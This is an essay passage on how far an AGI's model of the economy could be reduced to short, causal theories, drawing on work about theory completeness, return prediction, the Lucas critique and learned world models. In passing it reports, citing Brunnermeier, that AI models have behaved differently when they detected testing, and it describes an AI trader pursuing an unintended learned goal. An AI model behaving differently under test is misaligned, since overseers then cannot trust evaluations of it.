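completeness = ---------------------------------------------------------
               error of a naive guess − error of the best possible predictor
```

A theory with a completeness of 0 does no better than the guess, and one with a completeness of 1 does as well as anything could with the same information.

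Their clearest case uses the answers of 179 students in Zurich. Each student looked at 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes and named the certain payment that seemed just as good. The naive guess is the lottery's average payout, which gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, has four adjustable numbers and brings the error down to 68.43. The best predictor is a table that lists the average answer for each of the 50 lotteries. Its error is still 65.58, because students disagreed about the same lottery. So the theory's completeness is

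```
(103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58)  =  35.38 / 38.23  ≈  0.925
```

which Fudenberg and colleagues report as 92%. Four numbers did almost as well as fifty. Someone who saw only the error of 68.43 would have thought the theory was poor.

Scores on their other problems varied more. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on two sets of games and 97% complete on a third, in which one option clearly had the best average payoff. In another task, people tried to write down eight coin flips that looked random, and a theory for predicting the eighth flip from the first seven was only 14% complete.

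A short account can exist even when existing theories score low. An earlier version of *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) also tried predicting the eighth flip from only the number of heads so far. This takes a table of eight entries, compared with 128 for every possible sequence, and it captured 59% of what was predictable. Theorists had missed most of this short account. Liang's survey describes a similar case, in which an established theory of how people play one game repeatedly was about 30% complete. Researchers examined which inputs a better algorithm relied on, and noticed that players sorted their options into two groups and tended to avoid repeating themselves within a group. With that added, the theory predicted as well as the best algorithm.

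High scores can also mislead, because a flexible theory fits almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) introduced a measure of this called restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of answers, tune the theory to each pattern, and measure the remaining error. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit every pattern. The paper pairs restrictiveness with completeness, so a good theory has to fit real behaviour well and invented behaviour poorly. Liang reports a restrictiveness of 0.28 for prospect theory on lotteries with two outcomes, so it would also have fitted many patterns that no student produced. Lotteries with more outcomes would test the theory harder.

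Counting parameters isn't a reliable way to measure a theory's flexibility. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of risky choice with two parameters each. In one, people value each extra unit of money less than the one before, and in the other, they misjudge probabilities. When Cueva simulated choices from the first theory, the standard criteria, which penalise each parameter equally, picked the right theory only 48% of the time. Cueva instead treats a theory as a code for compressing data and chooses the one that gives the shortest total description, after a penalty for the range of data it could have fitted. This criterion was right 99% of the time. The penalties were 1.88 and 5.12 on a logarithmic scale, so the second theory could fit a range of data about 26 times as wide. On the lottery data from the same Zurich study, the criterion ranked simpler theories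 above the fuller versions of prospect theory, so there may be a shorter account of those choices than there first appeared to be.

Completeness also scores a theory at its best setting, which researchers choose after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts every setting the theory allows, weighted by how likely the theory makes it. The cobweb model with its slopes left open would score lower on this measure, because it allows both a market that settles and one whose swings keep growing.

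The lottery result comes from students who answered alone, so it does not show that an economy is 92% explained. People in markets respond to each other, and the growers who switch between forecasts show that simple behaviour can produce chaotic prices. The table of best predictions also needed 179 answers to each lottery, whereas each year in a country's history happens only once. Where such a table is impossible, economists can use a powerful algorithm as the benchmark. The resulting score is an upper bound, because a better predictor might exist.

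An AGI would make a very good benchmark. Suppose a naive forecast of inflation has an error of 2, an economist's theory has an error of 1.4, and the AGI has an error of 1. The theory is then at most 60% complete. But the score depends on what information each is given. If the AGI also reads the accounts of a million firms, its advantage may come from the extra data, and the theory may still capture nearly everything in the published statistics.

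The score also depends on the question. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a model might accurately predict that a price cut will raise total sales by 5% but fail to predict which customers will buy more. Likewise, an account of the economy could be nearly complete for a finance ministry's questions but nearly useless to a shop deciding which customers should get a coupon.

### Twelve thousand features and a one-line rule

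The stock market seemed to provide strong evidence against short accounts. Statisticians usually prefer a model with few parameters, because a large one can fit chance patterns in its training data and then forecast badly. But *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) offers a proof that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. An earlier set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), gives the example of the language model GPT-3, which used 175 billion parameters, a wasteful number by the traditional rule.

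Their most striking model forecast the return on the American stock market from 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. It turned these into 12,000 features by taking sines and cosines of random mixtures of the variables. Each month, it estimated 12,000 coefficients from only the previous 12 months of data and forecast the next month's return. Over many decades, a strategy of investing more when the forecast was higher made money beyond what the market's rise could explain.

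With so few observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The method chooses the set whose squares have the lowest sum. Suppose there is one observation, a return of 4, and two features that both equal 1. Coefficients of 4 and 0 would fit, as would 7 and −3, but the method chooses 2 and 2. It does the same with 12,000 features, so each one has only a small effect.

Nagel (2025) showed in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that when features greatly outnumber months, this model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with more weight on months whose 15 variables resemble today's. Most of these variables change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the last one. Trading on the forecast therefore amounts to momentum, the strategy of betting that the market will keep moving as it has recently. When the variables fluctuate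 sharply, even recent months differ from today, so all the weights shrink and the bets get smaller.

Nagel could approximate the 12,000 features with one line:

```
forecast = (0.05 / V) × (12 × r1 + 11 × r2 + … + 1 × r12) / 78
```

Here r1 is last month's return, r12 is the return a year ago, and V is the average variance of the 15 variables over the year. Last month gets about 15% of the weight and the oldest month about 1%, and doubling V halves the bet. This rule earned more for its risk than the large model, with an information ratio (extra return divided by extra risk) of 0.388 compared with 0.255. After Nagel accounted for the simple rule's returns, the large model's extra return fell by about two-thirds, and the rest could easily have been luck.

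Nagel tested whether the model had discovered momentum in the data by altering the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data would have reversed its bets, but this one kept betting on momentum and did badly. Nagel also scrambled the 15 variables, which removed most of their information about future returns but preserved their volatility and how slowly they changed. The strategy performed almost as well as it had with the original variables. Almost all of its historical gains had come by the 1970s.

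A later test, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), finds an even simpler explanation. In its version of the 12,000-feature model, the slopes shrink towards zero, so the forecast is little more than the historical average. The strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.82 with the simple benchmark's before 1975 and 0.91 afterwards. The two critiques give different rules, but both rules are very short.

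Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that these criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, roughly how many parameters it has, from its effective complexity, roughly how freely it can use them. One critic had found that the advantage of large models disappeared if researchers averaged the forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model.

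This is a reasonable answer to that critic, but it doesn't explain why the model bet the wrong way on Nagel's altered data. On the 12-month case, Nagel has the better argument. The general theorem could still be true, since his tests don't show that the real pattern of returns is simple. He thinks even several decades of data may not be enough to learn a complicated one.

Other work on the same problem partly supports each side. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows the original procedure and finds that any benefit from adding features ends at about 50 per observation, or 600 features for 12 months of data. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) develops a way to estimate the minimum amount of predictability that a model misses because its data is limited. Returns could therefore be more predictable than any present forecast suggests. If so, the missing pattern may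 take a long description, and an AGI with the same century of data would also have trouble learning it.

A short account may also be hard to find without a very large search. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two ways of building a model of asset prices from a long list of candidate features, one using all of them and the other only a few. The selective model earned more for its risk only when the list was very long, so a researcher who stopped at a shorter list would have preferred the model that used every feature. A short list of features is easier to study than a long one, but a person might still not recognise what the chosen features mean.

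Nagel's paper is also an example of what interpretability researchers hope to do. He reduced thousands of coefficients to a rule that anyone can follow. The rule explains the model, but it doesn't explain why momentum used to be profitable in the market.

### When only a few combinations of parameters matter

A simulated economy can have dozens of parameters, such as how quickly firms change prices or how much households save. Bouchaud's research group has studied how many of them make a difference. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) describes the procedure. Researchers pick a starting point, move each parameter slightly up and down, and record how the simulation's output changes. From these records, they calculate which combinations of parameters have the most effect. For a small step along one of these combinations,

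```
average squared change in output  ≈  ½ × λ × (length of step)²
```

where λ measures how strongly the output responds. (Mathematically, the combinations are the eigenvectors of a Hessian matrix and each λ is an eigenvalue.) A combination with a large λ is called stiff, and one with a small λ is sloppy. If λ is 100 for one combination and 0.0001 for another, it takes a step 1,000 times as long in the sloppy direction to change the output by the same amount.

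The growers' market has both. Two lines describe it, with a slope for buyers, a slope for growers, and a gap of 90 between the constants 100 and 10. Small changes to these three numbers can have very different effects:

| Change | Growers' slope ÷ buyers' slope | Resting price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 30 |
| Both slopes and the gap rise by 10% | 0.50 | 30 |
| Growers' slope rises by 10%, buyers' slope falls by 10% | 0.61 | 31.03 |

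The change in the second row is perfectly sloppy, because every price stays the same. In the third row the slopes change by the same percentages, but the resting price moves and the swings take longer to die out. This change also brings the market closer to a ratio of 1, where the swings never die out.

Larger models seem to behave similarly. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) found that both agent-based and DSGE models depend on only a few stiff combinations of parameters. In an agent-based model called Mark-0, these combinations pointed towards nearby phase transitions, where a small change in a parameter suddenly changes how the whole economy behaves. The paper uses them in an algorithm that searches for such transitions without testing every setting. A regulator could use the algorithm to learn which few changes to worry about, even if the simulation had too many parameters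 to study individually.

This is encouraging for people who expect an AGI's model to have a short account, since most of its parameters might hardly matter. But a stiff combination can mix twenty parameters in unequal amounts, and the mixture may have no name. The result also holds only around one starting point and only for the outputs the researchers chose to measure. A combination that barely affects total employment might greatly affect the wages of the poorest tenth of workers.

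The choice of output matters even in the growers' market. Doubling both slopes and the gap gives the other crop market described earlier, which has the same price record but responds differently to a government food reserve. If people simplified the model by dropping whatever didn't affect past prices, they would lose the information needed to predict the reserve's effect.

### Limits on any predictor

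Some things about an economy would be as hard for an AGI to predict as for anyone else. Prices on financial markets are the best-known example. Suppose a pattern in public data reveals that a share now selling for 100 will be worth 110 next month. Traders who notice the pattern will buy the share until its price is close to 110 today, and the pattern will disappear. Simple patterns disappear first because more people can find them. Whatever remains is likely to be complicated, small or expensive to exploit. An AGI that traded on such patterns would gradually remove them too.

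Outside financial markets, acting on a forecast doesn't necessarily make it wrong. If investors learn that a city will grow, they may pay more for its buildings right away, but the new residents will still need homes and will probably push up rents. Builders might respond to the forecast by building enough homes to keep rents down, but that would take years. The stock market may therefore be a bad guide to how predictable the rest of the economy is.

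Sensitivity to small differences also limits forecasts. In the market with strong growers, an error in the starting price grows by half each season. If an AGI measured that price 100 times as precisely as economists do, its forecasts would stay accurate for about 11 more seasons than theirs, and another hundredfold improvement would add about 11 more.

Bouchaud points out that the probability of a rare event can depend exponentially on a model's parameters, which makes it "unknowable in practice". Suppose the yearly probability of a crash is e^(−k), and researchers know only that k is between 4 and 6. Crashes could then come anywhere from once in 55 years to once in 403 years on average. Although the formula is short, a century of records could not determine the risk precisely, and an AGI would need other evidence about k to do much better.

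The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some things will remain unpredictable however good AI becomes. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of his working paper, describes one of his main examples, a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of unusually rich data, but Sunstein says their models did "only slightly better" than chance. He thinks that each life depends on too many interacting influences, and that interactions between complex systems make prediction much harder. For example, whether two people fall in love might depend on that morning's weather as well as on their childhoods.

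Sunstein accepts that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict all this, but he thinks collecting that much data is practically impossible. He also allows that AI might forecast better than people in some cases and give accurate ranges of probability. More data may narrow some of those ranges, but he thinks others will stay wide by their nature.

Sunstein's examples show that individual outcomes can be very hard to predict, but this matters less for forecasting an economy than for matching couples. Nobody can predict one coin flip, but 10,000 flips will almost always give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. Individual differences average out in national totals in the same way, except when a single event, such as a large bank's failure, hits many households at once. Sunstein extends his argument to economic and political outcomes, and it is strongest for events that affect many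 households at once.

Limits on prediction help people who want to understand an AGI's model of the economy. If no predictor can forecast a fact about next year, the AGI's model can't contain a hidden explanation that would let it do so. Its model has to be longer than ours only where our theories leave out something predictable.

### Where an AGI would have the advantage

Short rules seem to describe how people choose in simple situations, and also the overall behaviour of some simulated economies. An AGI might still do better than economists here by finding short rules they had overlooked, but people would know those rules too once someone stated them. For example, the number of heads predicted people's fake coin flips far better than a published theory did, and people could understand why it helped.

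An AGI could also know far more facts. "A firm that isn't paid may be unable to pay others" is a short rule, but applying it to a real economy takes a list of who owes whom, which might run to billions of entries. An economist could follow any one chain of defaults, understand why they spread, and rely on a computer for the rest. Hayek described this situation, in which one person can understand the theory but can't know all the facts.

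The harder case is a model that forecasts well because it contains millions of small exceptions, each valid only in particular circumstances. Liang's survey gives some reason to think that such exceptions are less useful for new questions. In one comparison, black-box algorithms predicted risky choices better than economic models when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but worse when they had to predict choices involving different lotteries. Those algorithms were trained on much less data about the world than an AGI would be, so an AGI's exceptions might carry over better.

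How much of an AGI's advantage could be explained briefly probably depends on what the AGI is for. An AGI advising on housing or taxes could get much of its advantage from better facts and from rules that people could learn. One that traded for profit would have to rely more on patterns that can't be stated briefly, because its competitors would already have traded on the simpler ones until they stopped being profitable.

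## Do predictive models learn causes, or patterns that break under intervention?

A theory can capture everything predictable in an economy's records and still be wrong about the effects of a new policy, because the records show how people behaved under the old ones. If a simulator forecasts well only until someone intervenes, running it doesn't explain what the intervention would do.

### The Lucas critique

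In the original growers' market, the price rule p(t) = 45 − 0.5 × p(t−1) fits every season on record. After a price of 40, it predicts 25. Suppose the farm ministry starts to publish a forecast each spring, and growers plant for the forecast price instead of last season's. If the ministry publishes 25, growers bring 35 units to market, and the price is 32.5 instead of the 25 it would have been if they had ignored the forecast.

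The ministry could instead look for a forecast that comes true when growers believe it. If it publishes a forecast f, the harvest is 10 + f, and the price is

```
price = 45 − 0.5 × f
```

This equals f only when f is 30. If the ministry publishes 30, the price goes straight from 40 to 30 and stays there.

At first, nobody would notice that the old rule had failed, because it also predicts that a price of 30 will be followed by another 30. The failure would show after the next accident, such as hail that destroys 10 of the 40 units and raises the price to 35. The old rule then predicts 27.5, but growers who trust the ministry plant for a price of 30, so the price returns to 30.

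Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. A relation like the price rule combines what people want, what they can do and what they expect, and a policy can change what they expect. In the example, buyers still take 100 − 2 × price, and growers still plant 10 units plus one for each unit of price they expect, but the growers' way of forecasting has changed. Someone could work out the effect of publishing a forecast from these separate parts, but not from the combined rule alone. Macroeconomists responded by building models, including DSGE models, from preferences, technology and constraints, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed.

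A model trained only to predict can still learn causes if its data include events that are almost interventions in Woodward's sense. Hail, for example, reduces the harvest without changing what buyers want. If the harvest falls by 10 and the price rises by 5, the slope of demand must be 2. A network trained on a century of hail, floods and tax changes in many countries would have much more to learn from than one trained on quiet years. An AGI would probably also have read economists' work on the Lucas critique. It might not use any of this when forecasting, and researchers have begun to test whether simpler systems do.

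### Planets without gravity

Physics is a good subject for such a test because the right answer is known. Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted where planets would be. Newton's laws explained those patterns and could also be used to answer questions unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler had also learned Newton's laws.

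Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of each body at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1), and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

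The researchers then gave it a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton,

```
force = G × m1 × m2 / r²
```

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to learn the new task. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

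They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't depend on the distance or the sun's mass. A simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

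The training examples included two correct forces from each test orbit, and the masses don't change along an orbit. The task was therefore arguably fair, even though a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and its answers followed another meaningless formula.

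Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks learn roughly as much about the board as they need to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then trained a network further to reproduce the board after each move. It often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

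An economic forecaster might do the same. Two of the earlier crop markets had the same price record but different slopes, so a network trained on prices alone couldn't have told them apart. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, and the networks still failed to keep track of it. So even with data on harvests and incomes, a network might not represent the slopes if it can forecast prices without them.

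These experiments tested the network on new tasks, though, not on interventions. The researchers didn't have the network predict, for example, where a planet would go if its sun suddenly became twice as heavy. The network was also trained only on coordinates, whereas an AGI would know Newton's law from textbooks. The result is most relevant to an AGI that has learned part of its economic model from raw records, as it might from millions of payments that no textbook describes.

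It isn't clear why the network failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, looks for the reason in inductive biases, a learning system's tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### What happens when the policy changes

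Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested changes of policy directly in simulated economies, each with a DSGE model that provided the correct answers. Xu trained five kinds of learning system, from a linear formula to transformers, to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the next period's shocks. The training data came from ordinary times under one policy. Xu then tested the systems on shocks five times the usual size, and on data from the same economy under a different policy.

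In the simplest economy, errors in ordinary times ranged from 0.004 to 0.08, where 1 is about the size of a variable's normal variation. Under the extreme shocks, the transformer's error rose to 3.8, while the linear formula's was 0.25. The most flexible systems generally did worst under extreme shocks.

The effect of a new policy varied much more. These are the transformer's errors in all eight economies, first after training on one policy and then after training on a wider range of policies and shocks:

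| Change of policy | Trained on one policy | Trained more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to start a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Stricter climate policy | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger control of public debt | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Interest rates react more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Interest rates also react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
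| Same as two rows above, in a European Central Bank model with 230 variables | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first four policies moved the economy into conditions that were absent from the transformer's training data. Making it cheaper to start a firm, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 (in the model's units). The other four kept the economy close to its usual state, so patterns learned under the old policy still worked fairly well. A learned model might therefore predict the effects of a central bank's small adjustments well for years and then fail on the first major reform.

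The wider training used the same number of examples, which the DSGE models generated under rare shocks and various policies. But the range of those policies included the test policies, so the last column doesn't measure how well a network performs under a policy unlike any in its training data. Xu says so, and also points out that the experiment lacks an important control. Equally varied data from a source with no economic theory behind it might have worked just as well.

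The networks were at a disadvantage because their input didn't state that the policy had changed, whereas a minister would tell an AGI which tax she had in mind. Xu also tuned them only modestly. In other ways the test was easy, because the networks had to predict only one step ahead and were given the coming shocks. A network that fails under these conditions would probably do worse in a ten-year simulation, where each error affects the next step.

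Xu also tried simpler ways of adding economic theory. A linear approximation to the correct DSGE model did worse under extreme shocks than a simple neural network, with an error of 0.80 compared with 0.37. Xu also penalised a network for breaking rules that must hold within each period, such as that spending adds up to output. This didn't help, because the network already satisfied those rules in ordinary times, and they don't determine how people weigh the present against the future.

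Part of the explanation applies to the growers too. If a model represents people's behaviour separately from the government's policy, a user can replace the policy and keep the rest. Xu notes that this isn't enough when people look ahead, because their behaviour today depends on the policy they expect in later years, so someone has to solve the whole model again. The ministry got its forecast of 30 by solving the model this way. The old price record would also have shown that the market settles at 30, but not that the price would go straight there once growers trusted the forecast.

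### A simulated United States

Mi and colleagues compared their hybrid model with data from the American economy. They simulated the model's households with a neural network trained on a survey of spending and work from 2014 to 2018, then tested it on households from 2020 to 2024.

Much of the 94.9% overlap between simulated and observed consumption may come from the starting figures. For each household, the network started from actual spending at an earlier interview and predicted only the change, and households that spend a lot usually go on spending a lot. The changes are a better test of whether the network has learned how people respond to events. Its error was 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours worked, on a scale where perfect predictions would score 0 and always guessing the average change would score 1. When household income fell, the typical predicted cut in spending was more than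 twice the real one.

For hours worked, the overlap was 78%. About 24% of people in the data didn't work, but the network predicted this for only 7%, which an economist using the model to study unemployment would need to know.

The forecasts for the whole economy have a similar weakness. Starting from actual figures a year earlier, the model predicted output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 to within 0.8%. But these totals usually change by only a few per cent a year, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly close. The researchers also started the model in 2014 and let it run without corrections. For 2020 to 2024, it predicted the level of output more accurately than an older economic model did, but it predicted annual growth no better and missed the fall in output in 2020.

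No economic model could be expected to predict a pandemic, so the researchers imposed one by cutting everyone's working hours by 8% in 2020 and restoring them in 2021. In the model, output fell and then recovered by 5.2%, compared with 6.1% in reality. Consumption recovered by 3.1%, compared with 8.5%. This was the closest the paper came to checking an intervention against a real economy. However, the 8% was hypothetical, not an estimate of the real shock, and the pandemic affected people's lives in many ways besides their working hours.

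The paper's experiments with government borrowing had no such check. In one, government debt rose to 180% of a year's output by 2018, compared with the actual 105%, and then fell to 121%. No data exist for that history, so the researchers compared the results with those from their own version of a model that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999.

| Short-run effect of early borrowing | Hybrid model | Gertler's model |
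|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.68% | +0.24% |
| Total investment | −2.19% | −1.95% |
| Productive capital | no change | −1.48% |
| Output | +0.10% | −0.49% |

Both models predict that people would spend more and that investment would fall, but their predictions differ on whether the country would produce more or less. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show which model is right. Even complete agreement would have been weak evidence, since both models could have contained the same mistake.

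The Lucas critique also applies to this experiment. The simulated households could respond to higher taxes or lower incomes, but only by rules learned from 2014 to 2018, when government debt was much lower. Real households that saw debt reach 180% of output might start saving for future tax rises or lose confidence in government bonds.

In another experiment, a language model tested possible taxes in the simulator before choosing one. By 2025, simulated output was 8.9% higher than when the language model chose without testing, mostly because lower taxes led people to work 13% more hours. But the researchers measured the improvement in the same simulator. If the simulated households react too strongly to taxes, a search for the best policy will select taxes that score well because of that error. A better search is more likely to select policies for which the simulator has little supporting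 data.

### What a robust adviser must contain

Some mathematical results are more encouraging. Suppose an AI correctly answers every question about what would happen if the government bought crops for a food reserve. It predicts that buying 18 units in the original market would raise the price by 9 in the first season. Dividing 18 by 9 gives a demand slope of 2. The price rule shows that the growers' slope is half the buyers', so it is 1. A person could recover the causal model from the AI's answers, so the AI must contain the same information in some form.

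Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues have generalised this idea. They proved that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. They also proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, each requiring many steps, must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions. Researchers could, in principle, extract that model from the agent's choices.

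The orbit experiment doesn't contradict these theorems, since the network was good at only one task. The theorems suggest that an AGI able to give good advice about many different policies couldn't be relying on superficial patterns alone. But someone would first have to establish that its advice was good by testing it on a very wide range of policies.

The theorems' assumptions also fit some economic decisions better than others. The causal theorem assumes that an agent's decisions don't change the conditions that determine whether those decisions are good. This is true of a farmer choosing a crop for the coming weather, but not of a central bank, whose interest rate affects the inflation it is trying to control. The other theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change. Hayek argued that nobody can see the full state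 of an economy, and according to the Lucas critique, its apparent rules change with policy.

Even where the theorems apply, they don't show that anyone could read the model. The AI in the example might store the two slopes as two numbers or spread them over a billion parameters. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to run interventions.

### When the growers use AI

The Lucas critique becomes more serious if AI systems make many of the economy's decisions. Brunnermeier argues that it then "bites twice".

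First, AI agents may adapt to new policies faster and more thoroughly than people do. After the tax of 6 on growers, the price took several seasons to settle at 32. If growers had good AI advisers, the price might reach 32 in the first season, and a model fitted to the slower response would be wrong for that season. If the advisers improved every few months, a model fitted to this year's growers might be out of date by the next policy announcement.

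Second, economists can't easily rely on stable goals, because an AI's goals are hidden in its parameters. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates to earn high returns for the risk it takes. Holding long-term bonds was a very good strategy in that period, so the system might have learned to hold them for their own sake. Its past trades would look the same whichever goal it had learned, so an economist who assumed its goal was high returns for the risk would mispredict its trades only once interest rates rose.

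AI agents could make economies easier to model, provided the models assume the right goals. DSGE models assume that households and firms pursue their goals consistently and understand their situation well. People often don't, but a competent AI adviser might come closer. In the growers' market, the theory that everyone forecasts correctly would then be more accurate than it is for human growers. But as the bond trader shows, an AI can pursue its goal very competently and still behave differently than a theory predicts, because the theory assumes a different goal.

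AI agents are also much easier to experiment on than people. An economist could test copies of an AI trader under a thousand different tax rates, which she can't do with a household. Brunnermeier recommends studying how AI systems' outputs respond to their inputs and repeating the tests on different systems and versions. He also cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when there were signs of testing. If AI traders do this, their behaviour in the laboratory may be a poor guide to their behaviour in the market.

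Results from one type of AI may not apply to another either. He describes a study in which traders using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, coordinated with each other more than traders based on language models, which behaved in more varied and unpredictable ways. A simulation of a market would need roughly the right mixture of the two. Regulators might not know the mixture, and a policy that favoured one type could change it.

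AI traders can learn from everything a central bank has published about its decisions. In Brunnermeier's adverse scenario, the traders can predict a bank that can't predict them. He thinks the bank should then use simple, strict rules rather than ones finely adjusted to the market's expected response. Simple rules treat good and bad risks alike, but they would do less damage when the bank's model of the market was wrong.

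### Building the theory in

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving a model its economic theory instead of having it learn one. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) treats the rules for how the economy moves from one state to the next as exactly known. A neural network learns only how people behave in equilibrium, where everyone makes the best choices available to them given what everyone else does, and markets clear.

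In the growers' market, economists would supply the lines for demand and planting, and the network would look for a forecast that comes true when all growers use it. Its error would be the difference between the forecast and the price that the forecast leads to:

```
error = f − (45 − 0.5 × f) = 1.5 × f − 45
```

A forecast of 25 has an error of −7.5, and a forecast of 30 has none. Calculating these errors doesn't require a price record, so the network could also train on taxes and harvests that have never occurred. If the government changed its policy, researchers could change the theory and retrain the network. This solves the problem with published forecasts, because the network never learns to treat the growers' old habits as fixed.

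However, the method can make the error zero for the wrong economy. If the real slope of demand were 3 instead of 2, a forecast of 30 would still pass the test, but the actual price would be 20. More data can't correct the theory in such a model unless the researchers allow the data to change it. Xu raises the same concern about training networks on data from a DSGE model. The simulated data are most useful for conditions that no real economy has been in, where nobody can check the theory.

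Thomas Sargent, who won the 2011 Nobel prize in economics and did much to develop this kind of theory, spoke about this question at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to NTU Singapore's *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026), he contrasted structural models, which describe people's preferences, technology and information, with merely descriptive statistical models, which he called data compression devices. The growers' price rule is of the second kind. It compresses a thousand seasons into one line and leaves out the separate slopes. This is a problem for Ruthenis's plan to find readable theories by compression, because a program given only prices would probably stop at the price rule. A program that also had records of harvests and hail might find the slopes.

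Sargent described rational expectations, the assumption that everyone in a model forecasts as well as the model does, as a shared world model. He also acknowledged that using such models to predict the effects of unprecedented policies requires an act of faith, because nobody could have learned those effects from the data. When economists study agents who have to learn, they find that the agents tend to reach a self-confirming equilibrium rather than rational expectations. In this equilibrium, the agents' beliefs are right about events they see often but may be wrong about rare ones.

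For example, suppose the growers have brought 40 units to market every year and always received 30 per unit. They believe that foreign merchants would buy any surplus at the same price. The merchants don't exist, but nothing has happened to reveal this. Then the government offers a subsidy of 20 per unit. The growers expect to receive 50 per unit, including the subsidy, so they plant 60 units, and the market price falls to 20. An AI trained only on data from the years before the subsidy could make the same mistake, and more data from similar years wouldn't correct it.

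Sargent has studied this question with artificial agents since the late 1980s. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues put agents in a simulated economy where no two traders each had what the other wanted, and the agents discovered the use of money by themselves. In 2026, he and Ziyue Yang used a variant of MuZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, to study whether such agents reach rational expectations or settle for beliefs that are only self-confirming. NTU Singapore's account doesn't include the answer, but according to it, Sargent said he and Yang learned about both the limits and the potential of world models.

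The government could find out what the subsidy would do by first offering it in one district with its own market, which would be much easier than waiting for a better theory or a larger network. The price there would fall, and both the growers and the AI would learn that the merchants weren't coming.

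## What people learn from a simulation they can run

A finance minister could run her housing subsidy through a good simulator a hundred times, get a correct answer about rents each time, and still know little about housing. Bouchaud thinks experimenting with simulated economies trains people's intuition. Psychologists have tested similar ideas since the 1970s, mostly with systems much simpler than an economy. Their participants usually got better at the task they practised, but often couldn't explain how the system worked.

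### Control without explanation

In an early experiment, Broadbent and Aston (1978) had teams of managers make decisions for a simulation of the British economy. The teams' decisions improved with practice, but the individual members got no better at answering multiple-choice questions about the principles behind the simulation.

Many later experiments used a simulated sugar factory, which runs on one equation:

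```
output(t) = 2 × workers(t) − output(t−1)
```

The computer counts workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and keeps both between 1 and 12. If the last output was 5 and the player hires 8, the next output is 11. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves the output up or down by 1. Players don't see the equation. They choose a number of workers, see the result, and try to keep the output at 9, though 8 and 10 also count as on target.

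Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, reported three experiments with simulated systems of this kind. Practice made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Control improved when people received the instruction and also talked through what they were doing, but talking alone made no difference.

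Some of the questions in this research were what-if questions, such as what the output will be if the last output was 6 and the factory now employs 9 (the answer is 12). The players had run the factory many times, choosing every intervention themselves. This practice gave them some control of the factory but didn't improve their answers. On Woodward's account, an explanation is what lets someone answer such questions, so the players hadn't gained an explanation of the factory.

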